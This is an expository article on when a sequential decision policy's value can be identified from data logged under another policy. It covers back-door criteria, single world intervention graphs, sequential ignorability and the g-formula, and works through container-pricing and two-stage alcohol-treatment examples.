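# When the value of an adaptive policy can be recovered from data logged under another policy: graphical criteria

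## The question, and how a causal graph encodes it

Off-policy evaluation is the problem of using records of decisions made under one policy to work out how well a different policy would have done. The records might cover prices and sales, treatments and recoveries, or moves in a game. Part of the problem is statistical, since records are finite and noisy. Another part would remain even with unlimited data, because two accounts of how the records came about can fit them equally well and still imply different results for the untried policy. Statisticians call this second problem identification. Causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows stand for direct causes, are a standard tool for it.

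Suppose a shipping company sells container slots on weekly departures. It has years of logged prices and bookings and wants to know what revenue a new pricing rule would bring. The obvious method is to average the revenue from weeks in which staff happened to charge what the new rule would have charged. In this example, half of all weeks fall in peak season, staff only charged 1,000 or 1,200 dollars, and average bookings were as follows:

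| Season | Bookings at 1,000 dollars | Bookings at 1,200 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 90 | 70 |
| Off-peak | 40 | 20 |

Suppose also that staff charged the high price in 80% of peak weeks and in 20% of off-peak weeks. The high-price weeks then average 60 bookings and 72,000 dollars, and the low-price weeks average 50 bookings and 50,000 dollars. A manager who trusted those averages would charge 1,200 dollars all year. That would bring 45 bookings and 54,000 dollars a week, while charging 1,000 dollars would bring 65 bookings and 65,000 dollars. The averages are misleading because they compare mostly peak weeks with mostly off-peak weeks, and the season affects bookings more than the price does.

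Adding a column for the season is enough to fix the problem here. The problem is worse when the reason for a decision isn't recorded. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, describe a statistician whose data include treatments that a doctor chose partly on private information. The doctor's choice is then related to the patient's prospects, so the logged outcomes differ from those the same treatment would produce if someone without that information assigned it.

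An example in Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, shows how misleading logged recovery rates can be. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. With one choice of the example's free parameter, a patient recovers under treatment 0 if the age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 only if it is below 0.3. The logged recovery rate is zero for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1, yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of the whole population and treatment 1 only 30%. If privacy rules keep ages out of the data, analysts cannot detect this reversal from the logs.

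### Policies, states and values

Andersen and Zhao (2025), in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, write a process with T decisions as a sequence:

X_1, A_1, X_2, A_2, ..., X_T, A_T, X_{T+1}

A_t is the decision at time t, and X_t is the information that arrives after A_{t-1} and before A_t. For the shipping company, A_t is a price, and X_{t+1} includes the bookings B_{t+1} that follow it.

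The *logging policy* is whatever process chose the decisions in the recorded data. It may be a written rule, or undocumented habits, hunches and phone calls. An *adaptive policy* g is a sequence of rules g_t(a_t | s_t), each giving the probability of choosing a_t when certain earlier variables, the *state* S_t, have the values s_t. Dawid and Didelez give the example of anticoagulant treatment, where the dose depends on the patient's previous clotting measurements. A fixed price list is a special case with an empty state.

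The choice of state variables limits both what the policy can react to and what a formula for the policy's value can use. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the first limit with a two-decision problem in which the outcome is good only if the last decision differs from a coin toss observed at the beginning. A policy that remembers the toss can succeed every time, while any policy that uses only the latest observation succeeds half the time.

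The *reward* R_t is the part of the record that measures success at time t. For the seller, R_{t+1} is the price times the bookings, A_t B_{t+1}. The *value* of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, sometimes with later rewards discounted, or the expected final reward if only the end result matters. The conditions on states also use the *new variables* N_t = (R_t ∪ S_t) ∩ X_t, which are the members of X_t that serve as rewards or belong to the state. Last week's bookings are usually among them, but a weather report is not if it affects neither the revenue calculation nor the policy.

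### When the logs determine the value

A full causal model has, for every variable, a function that produces its value from its direct causes and random noise. Researchers rarely know these functions, and the causal graph keeps only the list of their inputs. A directed edge from one variable to another means that the first may be a direct cause of the second, and a bidirected edge (↔) means that the two may share a hidden cause. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, the assumptions lie in the missing edges, because an edge only permits an influence, while a missing edge rules one out.

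The value of a policy is *identifiable*, or recoverable, from a graph if every model that fits the graph and the logged data gives the same value. In symbols, for any two models M_1 and M_2 that fit the graph,

if P(V; M_1) = P(V; M_2) > 0, then value(g; M_1) = value(g; M_2),

where P(V; M) is the joint distribution of all the recorded variables under model M.

The definition fails in a graph with two variables, the price and whether the ship fills up, joined by both a directed edge from price to filling and a bidirected edge. Suppose that staff charged the high price in half of all weeks, and that ships filled in 80% of high-price weeks and 20% of low-price weeks. In one model, customers take a high price as a sign of reliable service, and the price alone produces the difference. In another, the price has no effect. Demand is strong in half of all weeks, staff sense this and charge the high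 price in exactly those weeks, and ships fill in 80% of strong weeks and 20% of weak ones. Both models produce logs with the same distribution, but charging the high price every week would fill 80% of ships if customers respond to the price and 50% if they do not. Neither more weeks of the same data nor a better estimator could show which figure is correct.

The definition requires a positive distribution in order to exclude a separate problem, gaps in the logs. For evaluating a policy, the relevant condition is *positivity*, which means that each decision the formula needs must have non-zero probability in the logs at each state, P(A_t = a_t | S_t = s_t) > 0. The clinic above violates this condition because no patient below 0.8 ever received treatment 0. Even if the ages were on file, the data would not show how such patients respond to that treatment.

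### Reading a graph: paths, colliders and separation

A path is a sequence of connected edges, pointing in any direction, that passes through no variable more than once. Whether a path carries statistical dependence depends on how the arrowheads meet along it.

In the chain price → bookings → loading time, the price and the loading time are dependent. Conditioning on bookings blocks the path, so once the number of bookings is known, the price adds nothing to a forecast of the loading time. A path through a common cause, such as price ← season → bookings, is also open until we condition on the common cause, here the season.

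A *collider*, a variable on a path where two arrowheads meet, reverses this. Late departure is a collider in heavy bookings → late departure ← storm. Suppose heavy bookings and storms each occur in half of all weeks, independently, and the ship leaves late exactly when at least one of them occurs. In the weeks it leaves late, bookings are always heavy if there is no storm, but heavy only half the time if there is one. Conditioning on the collider has made two independent causes dependent. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as a customer's complaint about the delay, can do the same.

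A bidirected edge acts like a common cause that nobody can condition on. It has an arrowhead at both ends, so it can help make a variable a collider. For example, port news is a collider in price ↔ port news ← storm.

In general, a set of variables L blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in L, or a collider that is not in L and has no effects in L. Two sets of variables are *m-separated* given L if L blocks every path between them. (For graphs without bidirected edges, this is usually called d-separation.) M-separation implies conditional independence in every distribution that the graph allows. Bareinboim and colleagues also quote the converse for d-separation, which is that if two sets are not d-separated given L, they are dependent given L in at least one distribution compatible with the graph.

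### One decision: the back-door criterion

With a single decision A and an outcome Y, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *back-door criterion* states when a set of recorded variables Z is enough to separate the effect of A from everything else that links A to Y. A back-door path is one that leaves A through an arrowhead pointing into A. The criterion has two parts: Z blocks every back-door path from A to Y, and no member of Z is an effect of A. If Z passes, and positivity holds, then the distribution of the outcome when someone sets the decision to a is

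P(Y(a) = y) = Σ_z P(Y = y | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z).

Y(a) is the outcome that would occur if the decision were a. In the shipping example, the only back-door path is price ← season → bookings, and the season blocks it. Expected bookings at the high price are 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45. The misleading average of 60 weights the same two numbers by 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of peak and off-peak weeks *among high-price weeks*. The adjustment only replaces P(z | a) with P(z).

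The same calculation works for an adaptive rule. The value of "charge 1,000 dollars in peak season and 1,200 dollars otherwise" is the revenue at the prescribed price in each season, averaged with the same season weights as before: 0.5 × 90,000 + 0.5 × 24,000 = 57,000 dollars a week. The g-formula extends this calculation to several decisions in a row.

### Splitting each decision in two

In *Single World Intervention Graphs*, Richardson and Robins modify the graph to explain why the criterion works and why Z must exclude effects of the decision. Adopting a policy changes only how decisions are made and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. They therefore split each decision into two nodes. One is the value that would have arisen naturally, which keeps all the incoming edges, and the other is the value that the intervention sets, which keeps all the outgoing edges. Every variable downstream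 of the set value gets a new label, Y(a) in place of Y, because it now stands for what would happen under the intervention.

In the shipping example the natural price still depends on the season but affects nothing. The set price affects bookings and ignores the season, unless the policy tells it otherwise. One path still joins the natural price to the bookings under the set price, and it runs through the season. Conditioning on the season blocks it. The formula then follows in two moves. Because the natural decision A and the outcome Y(a) are independent given Z,

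P(Y(a) = y | Z = z) = P(Y(a) = y | A = a, Z = z).

When the natural decision equals a, the intervention changes nothing, so Y(a) on the right-hand side is the logged Y. Averaging over Z gives the adjustment formula. The formula requires positivity because one cannot condition on A = a at values of Z where it never happens.

The split graph also gives a reason for the ban on adjusting for effects of the decision. Suppose the analyst adjusts for the space left on the ship at the end of the week, which depends on the price through bookings. The split graph contains the space that would be left under the set price. This is a different variable from the recorded space, which arose under whatever price staff charged, so separation given the first does not justify adjusting for the second.

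For policies that react to events, Andersen and Zhao use a version in which the set value of A_t receives arrows only from the state S_t. The natural value keeps the original causes of A_t, as they would turn out under the policy. For a second week's price, the natural value is the price staff would have quoted after seeing the bookings that the *policy's* first price produced. Arrows from hidden influences on the old decisions end at the natural values, not the set values, because the policy chooses using only the state and, at most, its own independent randomness.

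Split graphs are practical for plans with many decisions because one graph covers them all, whereas an older criterion by Pearl and Robins requires a separately altered graph for each decision. Richardson and Robins also use a split graph to correct a two-decision example in the 2009 edition of Pearl's textbook. Pearl had concluded that an independence fails, but the split graph shows that it holds.

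A split graph can always be drawn, but its distribution can't always be computed from the logs. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) shows that the distribution after one more split can be computed if no variable affected by the decision is connected to the decision by a chain of bidirected edges. The two-variable example of price and full ships violates this condition because a single bidirected edge connects the two. The condition is stricter than necessary for some purposes, since the distribution of one outcome can be recoverable even when this method can't recover the joint distribution of all the variables.

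None of this requires claims about what "would have" happened. Dawid and Didelez instead assume that certain conditional distributions are the same in the logs and under the new strategy. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, explain how split graphs correspond to Dawid's diagrams. Bartels (2026), in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions*, treats a split graph as representing both the logged and the intervened distribution, and derives formulas from it without using potential outcomes.

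### Two traditions, two starting points

Two research communities have studied sequences of decisions for decades, and they began from opposite ends.

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. The current state summarises everything about the past that matters for the future. In chess the state is the position on the board, and in a popular test problem where a moving cart balances a pole it is four numbers describing the cart and the pole. The researcher is given the state, and whoever chose the logged actions had nothing else to react to, so within each state those actions amount to a randomised experiment and there is no confounding.

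Andersen and Zhao complain that engineering and computer science contain "virtually no discussion" of whether off-policy learning is feasible. This understates recent causal work in the field, but it is true of the standard set-up. Bareinboim and colleagues show why the omission matters with an artificial inventory problem in which a hidden operating error affects both the manager's order and the day's profit. The logs satisfy the Markov property. In the logs, the average profit is 0.1 a day for every combination of stock and order, so no rule looks better than any other, yet a simple rule that depends only on the stock would earn 0.82 a day. They also prove that, when hidden causes of this kind are possible, for any such process there is another with the same logged transitions and rewards but different responses to intervention. A state can therefore fully summarise the past in the logs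 and still be useless for predicting the results of a new policy.

Biostatisticians study the *dynamic treatment regime*, a sequence of treatment rules that may use the patient's whole recorded history. This work goes back to James Robins in 1986 and starts from confounding. Physicians choose treatments for reasons, and an analyst has to argue that the records contain the reasons that matter. The analyst doesn't have to argue that the state is a sufficient summary of the recorded history, because the state is that whole history. Conditioning on all of it is workable for a handful of treatment decisions. But after one year, a seller who changes prices weekly would be conditioning on about a hundred past prices and booking figures, and hardly any two histories in the logs would match.

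## A two-stage treatment: recovery when the state is the whole history

With only two decisions, an analyst can feasibly condition on everything recorded before each one. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example from the treatment of alcohol dependence. A physician notes a patient's initial condition S_1 and starts either behavioural therapy (X_1 = 0) or medication (X_1 = 1). After two months, the physician classifies the patient as a responder or a non-responder, S_2, and either continues the first treatment (X_2 = 0) or switches to a more intensive plan that combines the two (X_2 = 1). The outcome Y concerns abstinence over twelve months, simplified in the numerical version to success (1) or failure (0). The decisions X_1 and X_2 correspond to A_1 and A_2 in the general notation. The state is {S_1} at the first decision and the whole history {S_1, X_1, S_2} at the second.

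The graph also has a hidden variable U, which might be the patient's motivation, with arrows to S_1, S_2 and Y but not to either treatment. In the numerical version, U affects only the outcome. Half of all patients have S_1 = 1. Physicians give medication to 50% of patients with S_1 = 0 and to 95% of those with S_1 = 1. Two months later, they choose the intensive plan for 50% of patients with S_2 = 0 and for 95% of those with S_2 = 1.

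The policy sets X_1 = 0 and then X_2 = 1, so everyone starts on behavioural therapy and then moves to the intensive plan. It ignores the covariates, but the formulas below also work for rules that use them. In this example, no rule based on the recorded history does better.

### Sequential ignorability

Recovery depends on *sequential ignorability*, a condition that goes back to Robins's 1986 paper. It holds if, at each decision, among patients with the same recorded history, the physician's choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patient would fare under the policy. Physicians may base their choices on anything in the records and on chance, but not on unrecorded information that also predicts the outcome.

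Andersen and Zhao state this as a condition on the split graph, where each decision has a natural value and a set value. For every t, the natural value of A_t must be m-separated from the final reward under the policy, given the state S_t and the natural values of the earlier decisions.

The alcohol example satisfies the criterion. The natural value of X_2 has no outgoing edges, and its incoming edges all come from the recorded history, so every path from it to Y starts backwards along an arrow to S_1, X_1 or S_2. Because that arrow leaves the variable, the variable is not a collider on the path, and conditioning on it blocks the path. The same argument works for X_1 and S_1. It would fail if there were an arrow from U to X_1, because the path X_1 ← U → Y has no recorded variable between X_1 and Y.

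Some hidden causes of a treatment do not prevent recovery of a policy's value. Bareinboim and colleagues give a second example in which X_1 shares a hidden cause with S_1, X_2 shares another with S_2, and the outcome depends only on S_1, X_2 and noise. Conditioning on S_1 blocks every relevant path, so the value computed from the logs for the test policy is correct, at 0.9. Assuming that treatments share no hidden causes with other variables would have ruled out this case unnecessarily.

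### Deriving the g-formula

Write h for the history (s_1, x_1, s_2) before the second treatment. The probability of a complete record in the logs is

P(s_1, x_1, s_2, x_2, y) = P(x_1 | s_1) P(x_2 | h) K,

where K = Σ_u P(u) P(s_1 | u) P(s_2 | s_1, x_1, u) P(y | h, x_2, u).

The two treatment factors stand outside the sum because physicians do not react to U. A new policy replaces them with g_1(x_1 | s_1) and g_2(x_2 | h) and leaves K as it was. Nobody can evaluate the sum in K without knowing U, but nobody has to, because K is also the logged probability of the record divided by the two treatment factors. The chain rule of probability splits that logged probability into

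P(s_1) P(x_1 | s_1) P(s_2 | s_1, x_1) P(x_2 | h) P(y | h, x_2),

so K = P(s_1) P(s_2 | s_1, x_1) P(y | h, x_2). Putting the policy's factors back gives the *g-formula*:

P_g(s_1, x_1, s_2, x_2, y) = P(s_1) g_1(x_1 | s_1) P(s_2 | s_1, x_1) g_2(x_2 | h) P(y | h, x_2).

With T decisions the pattern is the same. Every P(a_t | history) becomes g_t(a_t | history), and every other factor stays.

The derivation also explains why U does not prevent recovery here. The distribution of U among patients with a given history may differ from its distribution among all patients, particularly if U affects S_2. But the physician's choice adds no information about U beyond that history, so U has the same distribution among patients who reach the history in the logs and those who reach it under the policy. The success rate P(Y = 1 | h, x_2) therefore averages over the correct distribution of U, even if U is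 never observed.

Dawid and Didelez assume that the conditional distribution of each new observation given the recorded history is the same in the logs and under the policy. They call this assumption *stability*, and they read Robins's 1986 argument as requiring no other assumption.

### Two ways to do the same sum

The value is the sum of y P_g over all possible records. *Dynamic programming* does the sum from the last decision backwards. It first finds the expected outcome for each history and second treatment, then averages over what can happen between the two treatments:

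Q_2(h, x_2) = E[Y | h, x_2]

Q_1(s_1, x_1) = Σ_{s_2} P(s_2 | s_1, x_1) Σ_{x_2} g_2(x_2 | h) Q_2(h, x_2)

value = Σ_{s_1} P(s_1) Σ_{x_1} g_1(x_1 | s_1) Q_1(s_1, x_1).

These are the success rates for "X_1 = 0, then X_2 = 1" and the two ways of weighting them. The logged shares come from Bareinboim and colleagues' joint probability table.

| S_1 | S_2 | Success rate after "0, then 1" | Share of the patients who received "0, then 1" in the logs | Share if everyone received it |
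|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.985 | 29% | 24% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.785 | 62% | 26% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.785 | 3% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.215 | 6% | 27% |

After behavioural therapy, 52.5% of patients with S_1 = 0 reach S_2 = 1, so their Q_1 is 0.475 × 0.985 + 0.525 × 0.785 = 0.880. For patients with S_1 = 1, Q_1 is 0.472. Each group is half the population, so the policy's value is the average of 0.880 and 0.472, which is 0.676.

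*Inverse propensity weighting* starts from the records that match the policy. It divides each one by the probability, given the history, that physicians would have chosen those treatments. In symbols,

value = Σ y P(s_1, x_1, s_2, x_2, y) × [g_1(x_1 | s_1) g_2(x_2 | h)] / [P(x_1 | s_1) P(x_2 | h)],

which is the g-formula before the chain rule cancels the treatment factors. A patient with S_1 = 0 and S_2 = 0 had a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 of receiving the sequence and gets a weight of 4. A patient with S_1 = 1 and S_2 = 0 had a probability of only 0.047 × 0.5 and gets a weight of about 42. With the printed probabilities of a match that ended in success, the sum is

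0.0585 × 4 + 0.0982 × 2.1 + 0.0042 × 42.2 + 0.0027 × 22.1 = 0.677.

The last digit differs from that of the first calculation only because the printed entries are rounded. Bareinboim and colleagues report 0.6757 by both methods and by running the policy in the model itself.

### Why the raw average is wrong

The simplest analysis would average the outcomes of the patients who received "0, then 1". These patients make up 0.2023 of all records, and those among them who had a success make up 0.1636 of all records, so the average is 0.81. This average uses the same four success rates as before but, as in the shipping example, gives them the wrong weights. Patients with S_1 = 0 are half the population but 91% of those who received the sequence, because physicians rarely gave behavioural therapy first when S_1 = 1.

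A second distortion works in the opposite direction. Physicians gave the intensive plan mostly to patients with S_2 = 1, who do worse on it than patients with S_2 = 0. Leaving covariates out of the g-formula one at a time separates the two errors:

| Covariates in the formula | Computed value |
|---|---|
| S_1 and S_2 | 0.68 |
| S_1 only | 0.62 |
| S_2 only | 0.84 |
| Neither | 0.81 |

Leaving only S_1 out of the adjustment makes the answer too high, and leaving only S_2 out makes it too low. When both are left out, the errors partly cancel, so an analyst who starts with no covariates and adds S_2 gets further from the truth. Adjusting for only one of them leaves a back-door path open, and blocking more back-door paths does not always bring the answer closer to the truth.

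The analyst must also average over the two covariates correctly. The g-formula weights S_2 by P(s_2 | s_1, x_1), with x_1 set to the policy's choice. If the analyst instead treats S_1 and S_2 as one set of background variables and weights the four success rates by how common each combination is in the logs, the result is 0.668. This is wrong because S_2 is partly a result of X_1. Most logged patients took medication first, which makes S_2 = 1 slightly more common than it would be if everyone began with behavioural therapy. The error is small here because the first treatment barely affects S_2, but it can be larger in other problems. Dawid and Didelez note that Robins made the same criticism of traditional regression, which can give biased results even when sequential ignorability holds.

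### When the hidden variable also drives treatment

Bareinboim and colleagues also use versions of the example in which physicians react to U. In one, patients with high U are more likely to get medication first and less likely to get the intensive plan afterwards. Those who receive "0, then 1" therefore tend to have low U, which makes success less likely. Applying the g-formula to these logs with both covariates gives about 0.58, but the true value is still 0.676 because the mechanism that produces outcomes hasn't changed.

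The mistake cannot be detected from the records, because the chain rule factors any joint distribution of the five recorded variables into a model in which physicians choose from the recorded history alone, and that model fits the logs perfectly. Justifying sequential ignorability therefore requires knowledge of how physicians made their decisions.

Logs of this kind can still bound a policy's success rate. In the same version of the example, the recorded data imply that "X_1 = 1, then X_2 = 0" succeeds at most 62.8% of the time. The policy "0, then 1" succeeds 67.6% of the time, so an experimenter who learned this could reject "1, then 0" without trying it on anyone.

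A more secure remedy is to control how physicians assign treatment. If they follow a known rule that uses only the recorded history and its own independent randomness, U cannot influence treatment and sequential ignorability holds by design. Trials that randomise each patient again at every stage work this way. The same trial can be used to evaluate many policies besides the one it followed, provided that it gives every treatment they need a positive probability.

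### What a full-history state takes care of

Andersen and Zhao's criterion for a state has three parts. States must be *nested*, meaning that a variable never returns once it is dropped. They must be *memoryless*, meaning that the current state m-separates the earlier states and decisions it no longer contains from the next new variables. The decisions must also be unconfounded given the state.

A state that contains the whole recorded history satisfies the first two parts trivially, so only confounding remains to be checked. The state never drops a variable, so none can return. Memorylessness concerns only earlier variables outside the current state, and there are none.

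Their condition for the third part, *dynamic unconfoundedness*, is close to sequential ignorability. It requires each logged decision to be m-separated, given the state at that decision, from all later new variables in the split graph where only the later decisions follow the policy. In the alcohol example, the new variables after X_1 include S_2 as well as Y, whereas sequential ignorability involves only Y. Andersen and Zhao prove that, for a full-history state with a single final reward, dynamic unconfoundedness implies sequential ignorability. The converse holds if every state variable can affect the final reward, that is, has a directed path to it in the split graph.

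To see why the extra requirement is needed, suppose that X_1 and S_2 share a hidden cause, but that S_2 has no effect on Y and the policy ignores it. Sequential ignorability holds because the hidden cause cannot distort the relation between X_1 and Y, but dynamic unconfoundedness fails because the effect of X_1 on S_2 is confounded. If S_2 did affect Y, directly or through the policy's next decision, the path from X_1 through the hidden cause to S_2 would continue to Y, and both conditions would fail.

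This mild requirement holds whenever the policy uses every covariate for at least one decision and every decision affects the final reward. It also holds for the fixed plan above, since S_1, S_2 and X_1 all affect Y directly. It lets the g-formula recover the joint distribution of all the recorded variables. An analyst who only wants the value can do without it by leaving out covariates that don't affect the reward.

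### The price of a long history

Both calculations divide by the probability of treatments given the history, either explicitly in the weights or implicitly by conditioning on the treatments. Positivity only requires that this probability isn't zero, but the estimates become imprecise when it is small. In the example, patients with S_1 = 1 who received "0, then 1" make up 1.8% of all records, so in a file of 1,000 patients, about 18 would have to represent 500.

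The problem grows quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose that physicians choose between two treatments with equal probability at every stage, regardless of the history. Positivity then holds by the widest possible margin at each decision. Even so, a fixed sequence of two decisions matches only a quarter of the records, and a sequence of ten matches about one in a thousand. A sequence of 20 matches a share of 0.5^20, or about one record in a million, and each match carries a weight of about a million. The same shares and weights apply to policies that adapt to the patient, if they prescribe a definite treatment at every stage.

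The loss is smaller when the new policy resembles the old one, so small changes to current practice are much easier to evaluate from logs than radical ones. If physicians already make the prescribed choice 95% of the time at each stage, about 36% of the records match all 20 decisions.

Dynamic programming doesn't need whole sequences to match, but with a full-history state it needs an expected outcome for every history. Even with one binary covariate per stage, there are about 550 billion possible histories before the twentieth decision. Analysts therefore fit a model, such as a linear regression or a neural network, that predicts outcomes for rare or unseen histories from similar ones. Weighting and dynamic programming give exactly the same answer if the distribution of the logs is known. With a finite file their answers can differ widely, because weighting relies on a few heavily weighted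 records and dynamic programming relies on the form of the fitted model. A shorter state would let the analyst pool many records that differ only in their distant past, and in some problems, such as a simple version of weekly container pricing, the analyst can do this without biasing the answer.

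## Weekly container prices: recovery from a short state

Andersen and Zhao's simplest pricing example has a graph in which one number can stand in for the whole history. Every week, a shipping company decides what to charge per 40-foot container, A_t, and customers then book B_{t+1} containers on the next ship. The company's revenue is R_{t+1} = A_t B_{t+1}. When staff choose A_t, they look at the previous price A_{t-1} and at the bookings B_t that it brought in. The same edges repeat every week:

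- A_{t-1} → A_t and B_t → A_t (how staff set the price)
- A_t → B_{t+1} (how customers respond)
- A_t → R_{t+1} and B_{t+1} → R_{t+1} (how revenue arises)

The missing edges keep the example simple. Customers respond to the current price and not to earlier ones. One week's bookings affect the next week's only by changing the price. Staff know nothing about coming demand beyond the two recorded figures. Few real shipping lines would satisfy all of these assumptions, but every path in the example can be checked by hand.

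The full history of prices and bookings would work as a state here, for the same reason as in the alcohol example. It is more useful to ask whether last week's price alone, S_t = {A_{t-1}}, also works.

### Three conditions on a state

Andersen and Zhao place three conditions on the states S_1, ..., S_T. As before, X_t is the information that arrives between decisions t-1 and t, and N_{t+1} contains the new variables after decision t that serve as rewards or enter the next state.

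1. *Nested states*: S_t ⊆ S_{t-1} ∪ {A_{t-1}} ∪ X_t for every t.
2. *Memorylessness*: for every t, S_t m-separates (S_{t-1} ∪ {A_{t-1}}) \ S_t from N_{t+1}.
3. *Dynamic back-door condition*: for all k ≤ t ≤ T, S_k blocks every path from A_k to N_{t+1} that has an arrowhead into A_k.

Nestedness means that an analyst can assemble each state from the previous state, the previous decision and the latest news.

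Memorylessness requires that the leftovers, the variables that were available one step ago but are not in the current state, carry no further information about the next new variables. The condition covers only one step back and one step ahead, but Andersen and Zhao prove that if the states are nested, it also makes the leftovers irrelevant to everything later, once the policy is making the decisions and its current decision is known.

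The dynamic back-door condition extends Pearl's criterion for a single decision. It has two time indices because it compares each decision with the new variables of every later period, and it uses the state at the time of the decision.

### Checking last week's price

With S_t = {A_{t-1}}, the next state {A_t} contains nothing from X_{t+1}, so the only new variable is the revenue R_{t+1}. (For the first decision, let X_1 contain the last price before the period of interest, A_0.)

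Nestedness holds at once, because A_{t-1} is the previous decision.

For memorylessness, the only leftover is A_{t-2}, the price two weeks ago. Several paths lead from it to R_{t+1}, among them

A_{t-2} → A_{t-1} → A_t → R_{t+1},

A_{t-2} → B_{t-1} → A_{t-1} → A_t → B_{t+1} → R_{t+1},

A_{t-2} → A_{t-1} → B_t → A_t → R_{t+1}.

Every path from a variable before last week's price, A_{t-1}, to a variable after it goes through A_{t-1}, because no edge joins an earlier variable directly to a later one. Each path leaves A_{t-1} along an outgoing arrow, so A_{t-1} is never a collider. Conditioning on A_{t-1} therefore blocks all of these paths.

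A back-door path from A_k must start with A_k ← A_{k-1} or A_k ← B_k. From A_{k-1} it can continue to B_k, to R_k or further into the past. From B_k it can continue only to A_{k-1} or R_k. To reach any later revenue it would have to pass through A_k again, but a path cannot visit a variable twice, so no back-door path reaches later revenue. The condition therefore holds for every k and t, and it would hold for any state. Staff react to past bookings, but those bookings can affect the future only through the price staff then set.

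So {A_{t-1}} passes. The larger state {A_{t-1}, B_t} also passes, because the variables it leaves out, A_{t-2} and B_{t-1}, lie behind A_{t-1}. A company that wants its rule to react to last week's bookings can use the larger state.

With three possible prices, the state {A_{t-1}} requires only nine average revenues, one for each pair of consecutive prices. A full history would require far more, since ten weeks of prices form 59,049 possible sequences, even without counting the bookings. To pool weeks from different parts of the year into the same nine averages, the analyst must also assume that customers respond in the same way throughout. This assumption, called *time-invariance*, is standard in work on MDPs. Andersen and Zhao point out that it has no bearing on identification, where the distribution of the logs is treated as known, but a company with one long record could hardly estimate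 that distribution without it.

### The formula

The main theorem of Andersen and Zhao states that if the three conditions hold, together with positivity, dynamic consistency and a proviso about rewards, then

P_g(n_1, a_1, ..., n_T, a_T, r_{T+1}) = P(r_{T+1} | s_T, a_T) × Π_{t=1}^{T} g_t(a_t | s_t) P(n_t | s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),

where the factor for n_1 is simply P(n_1). This is the g-formula with a short state wherever the full history used to stand. Everything on the right is either part of the new policy or a conditional probability in the logs.

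In the pricing example, positivity means that staff must sometimes have followed each price with every other price. The theorem requires all of these price changes, although the formula for a particular policy uses only those that policy might make.

*Dynamic consistency* extends the idea that an intervention changes nothing when it matches what would have happened anyway. If the policy takes over at decision t-1 and sets the price that staff would have charged, everything afterwards has the same distribution as if the policy had taken over one decision later. Andersen and Zhao prove that this holds whenever a structural model of the kind behind these graphs generates the data, so the analyst doesn't need to check it separately for the shipping market.

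A small example shows which parts of the formula come from the policy and which come from the logs. Suppose bookings in the logs average 60 at 1,000 dollars and 45 at 1,200 dollars, whatever the previous price was. After a week at 1,000 dollars, the new policy picks either price with equal probability, and after a week at 1,200 dollars, it always goes back to 1,000. The last price before the new policy starts is 1,000 dollars.

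In the first week, expected revenue is 0.5 × 60,000 + 0.5 × 54,000 = 57,000 dollars. The policy charges 1,200 in the second week only if it charged 1,000 in the first and then picked the higher price, which has probability 0.25. Expected revenue in the second week is therefore 0.75 × 60,000 + 0.25 × 54,000 = 58,500 dollars, and the two-week value is 115,500 dollars. The policy determines the probabilities of the price sequences, and the logs supply only the revenue at each price. It doesn't matter how often staff charged each price, as long as they sometimes did.

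### One week's revenue or the whole year's

The proviso requires R_t ⊆ S_t for t = 1, ..., T, so each reward before the last must belong to the state that follows it. The state {A_{t-1}} violates this because it does not contain last week's revenue, but the two-week calculation above is still valid.

Andersen and Zhao note that the proviso is unnecessary for finding the distribution of a single reward R_{T+1}. The analyst declares the earlier rewards empty, so the proviso has nothing to apply to. This is enough for an expected total, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The analyst can run the formula once for each week, treating that week's revenue as the final reward, and add the results, discounting them if required.

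The proviso matters for questions about several rewards jointly, such as a manager's risk of two bad weeks in a row, but it can be ignored for averages. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that staff look only at the previous price and that a hidden level of demand, strong or weak with equal probability, stays the same for two successive weeks. At 1,000 dollars, strong demand produces 80 bookings a week and weak demand produces 40. The state {A_{t-1}} still passes all three conditions, and the formula correctly gives an average revenue of 60,000 dollars a week and 120,000 in total. But if an analyst ignored the proviso and multiplied the weekly distributions together, the probability of two weak weeks would come out as one quarter instead of one half. Putting the first week's revenue in the state corrects this, because the formula then uses the distribution of the second week's revenue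 *given* the first.

### The proof, one decision at a time

The proof works by moving the moment at which the policy takes over. Suppose staff make the decisions before t and the policy makes decision t and all later ones. Write F_t(future | a_t, s_t) for the probability, under this arrangement, of the new variables and decisions that follow decision t, given that decision t is a_t and the state is s_t. The claim is that

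F_{t-1}(n_t, a_t, future | a_{t-1}, s_{t-1}) = P(n_t | a_{t-1}, s_{t-1}) g_t(a_t | s_t) F_t(future | a_t, s_t).

If this holds for every t, the analyst can remove the decisions one at a time until only the logs and the policy's rules remain. Each step of the argument uses one part of the theorem.

**Unconfoundedness.** On the left, the policy has set the price a_{t-1}. The split graph also contains a natural price, the one staff would have charged at that point. Given the state and the price actually set, the natural price is independent of what follows. We can therefore restrict to cases where the natural price is also a_{t-1} without changing the distribution of the future. Positivity guarantees that such cases exist.

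**Consistency.** In those cases the policy's first intervention made no difference, so the future has the same distribution as if staff had still set the price at t-1 and the policy had taken over at t. We can therefore replace the condition "the policy set a_{t-1}" with "staff charged a_{t-1}", which the logs record.

**Factorisation.** Because the policy now starts only at t, the new variables n_t arrive before it acts and keep their logged probability, P(n_t | a_{t-1}, s_{t-1}). The policy then chooses a_t with probability g_t(a_t | s_t). By the chain rule, the remaining factor is the probability of the future given a_t, s_t and any variables in a_{t-1} and s_{t-1} that are not in s_t.

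**Memorylessness.** The second condition makes exactly those leftover variables irrelevant. Dropping them turns the remaining factor into F_t(future | a_t, s_t), which completes the step.

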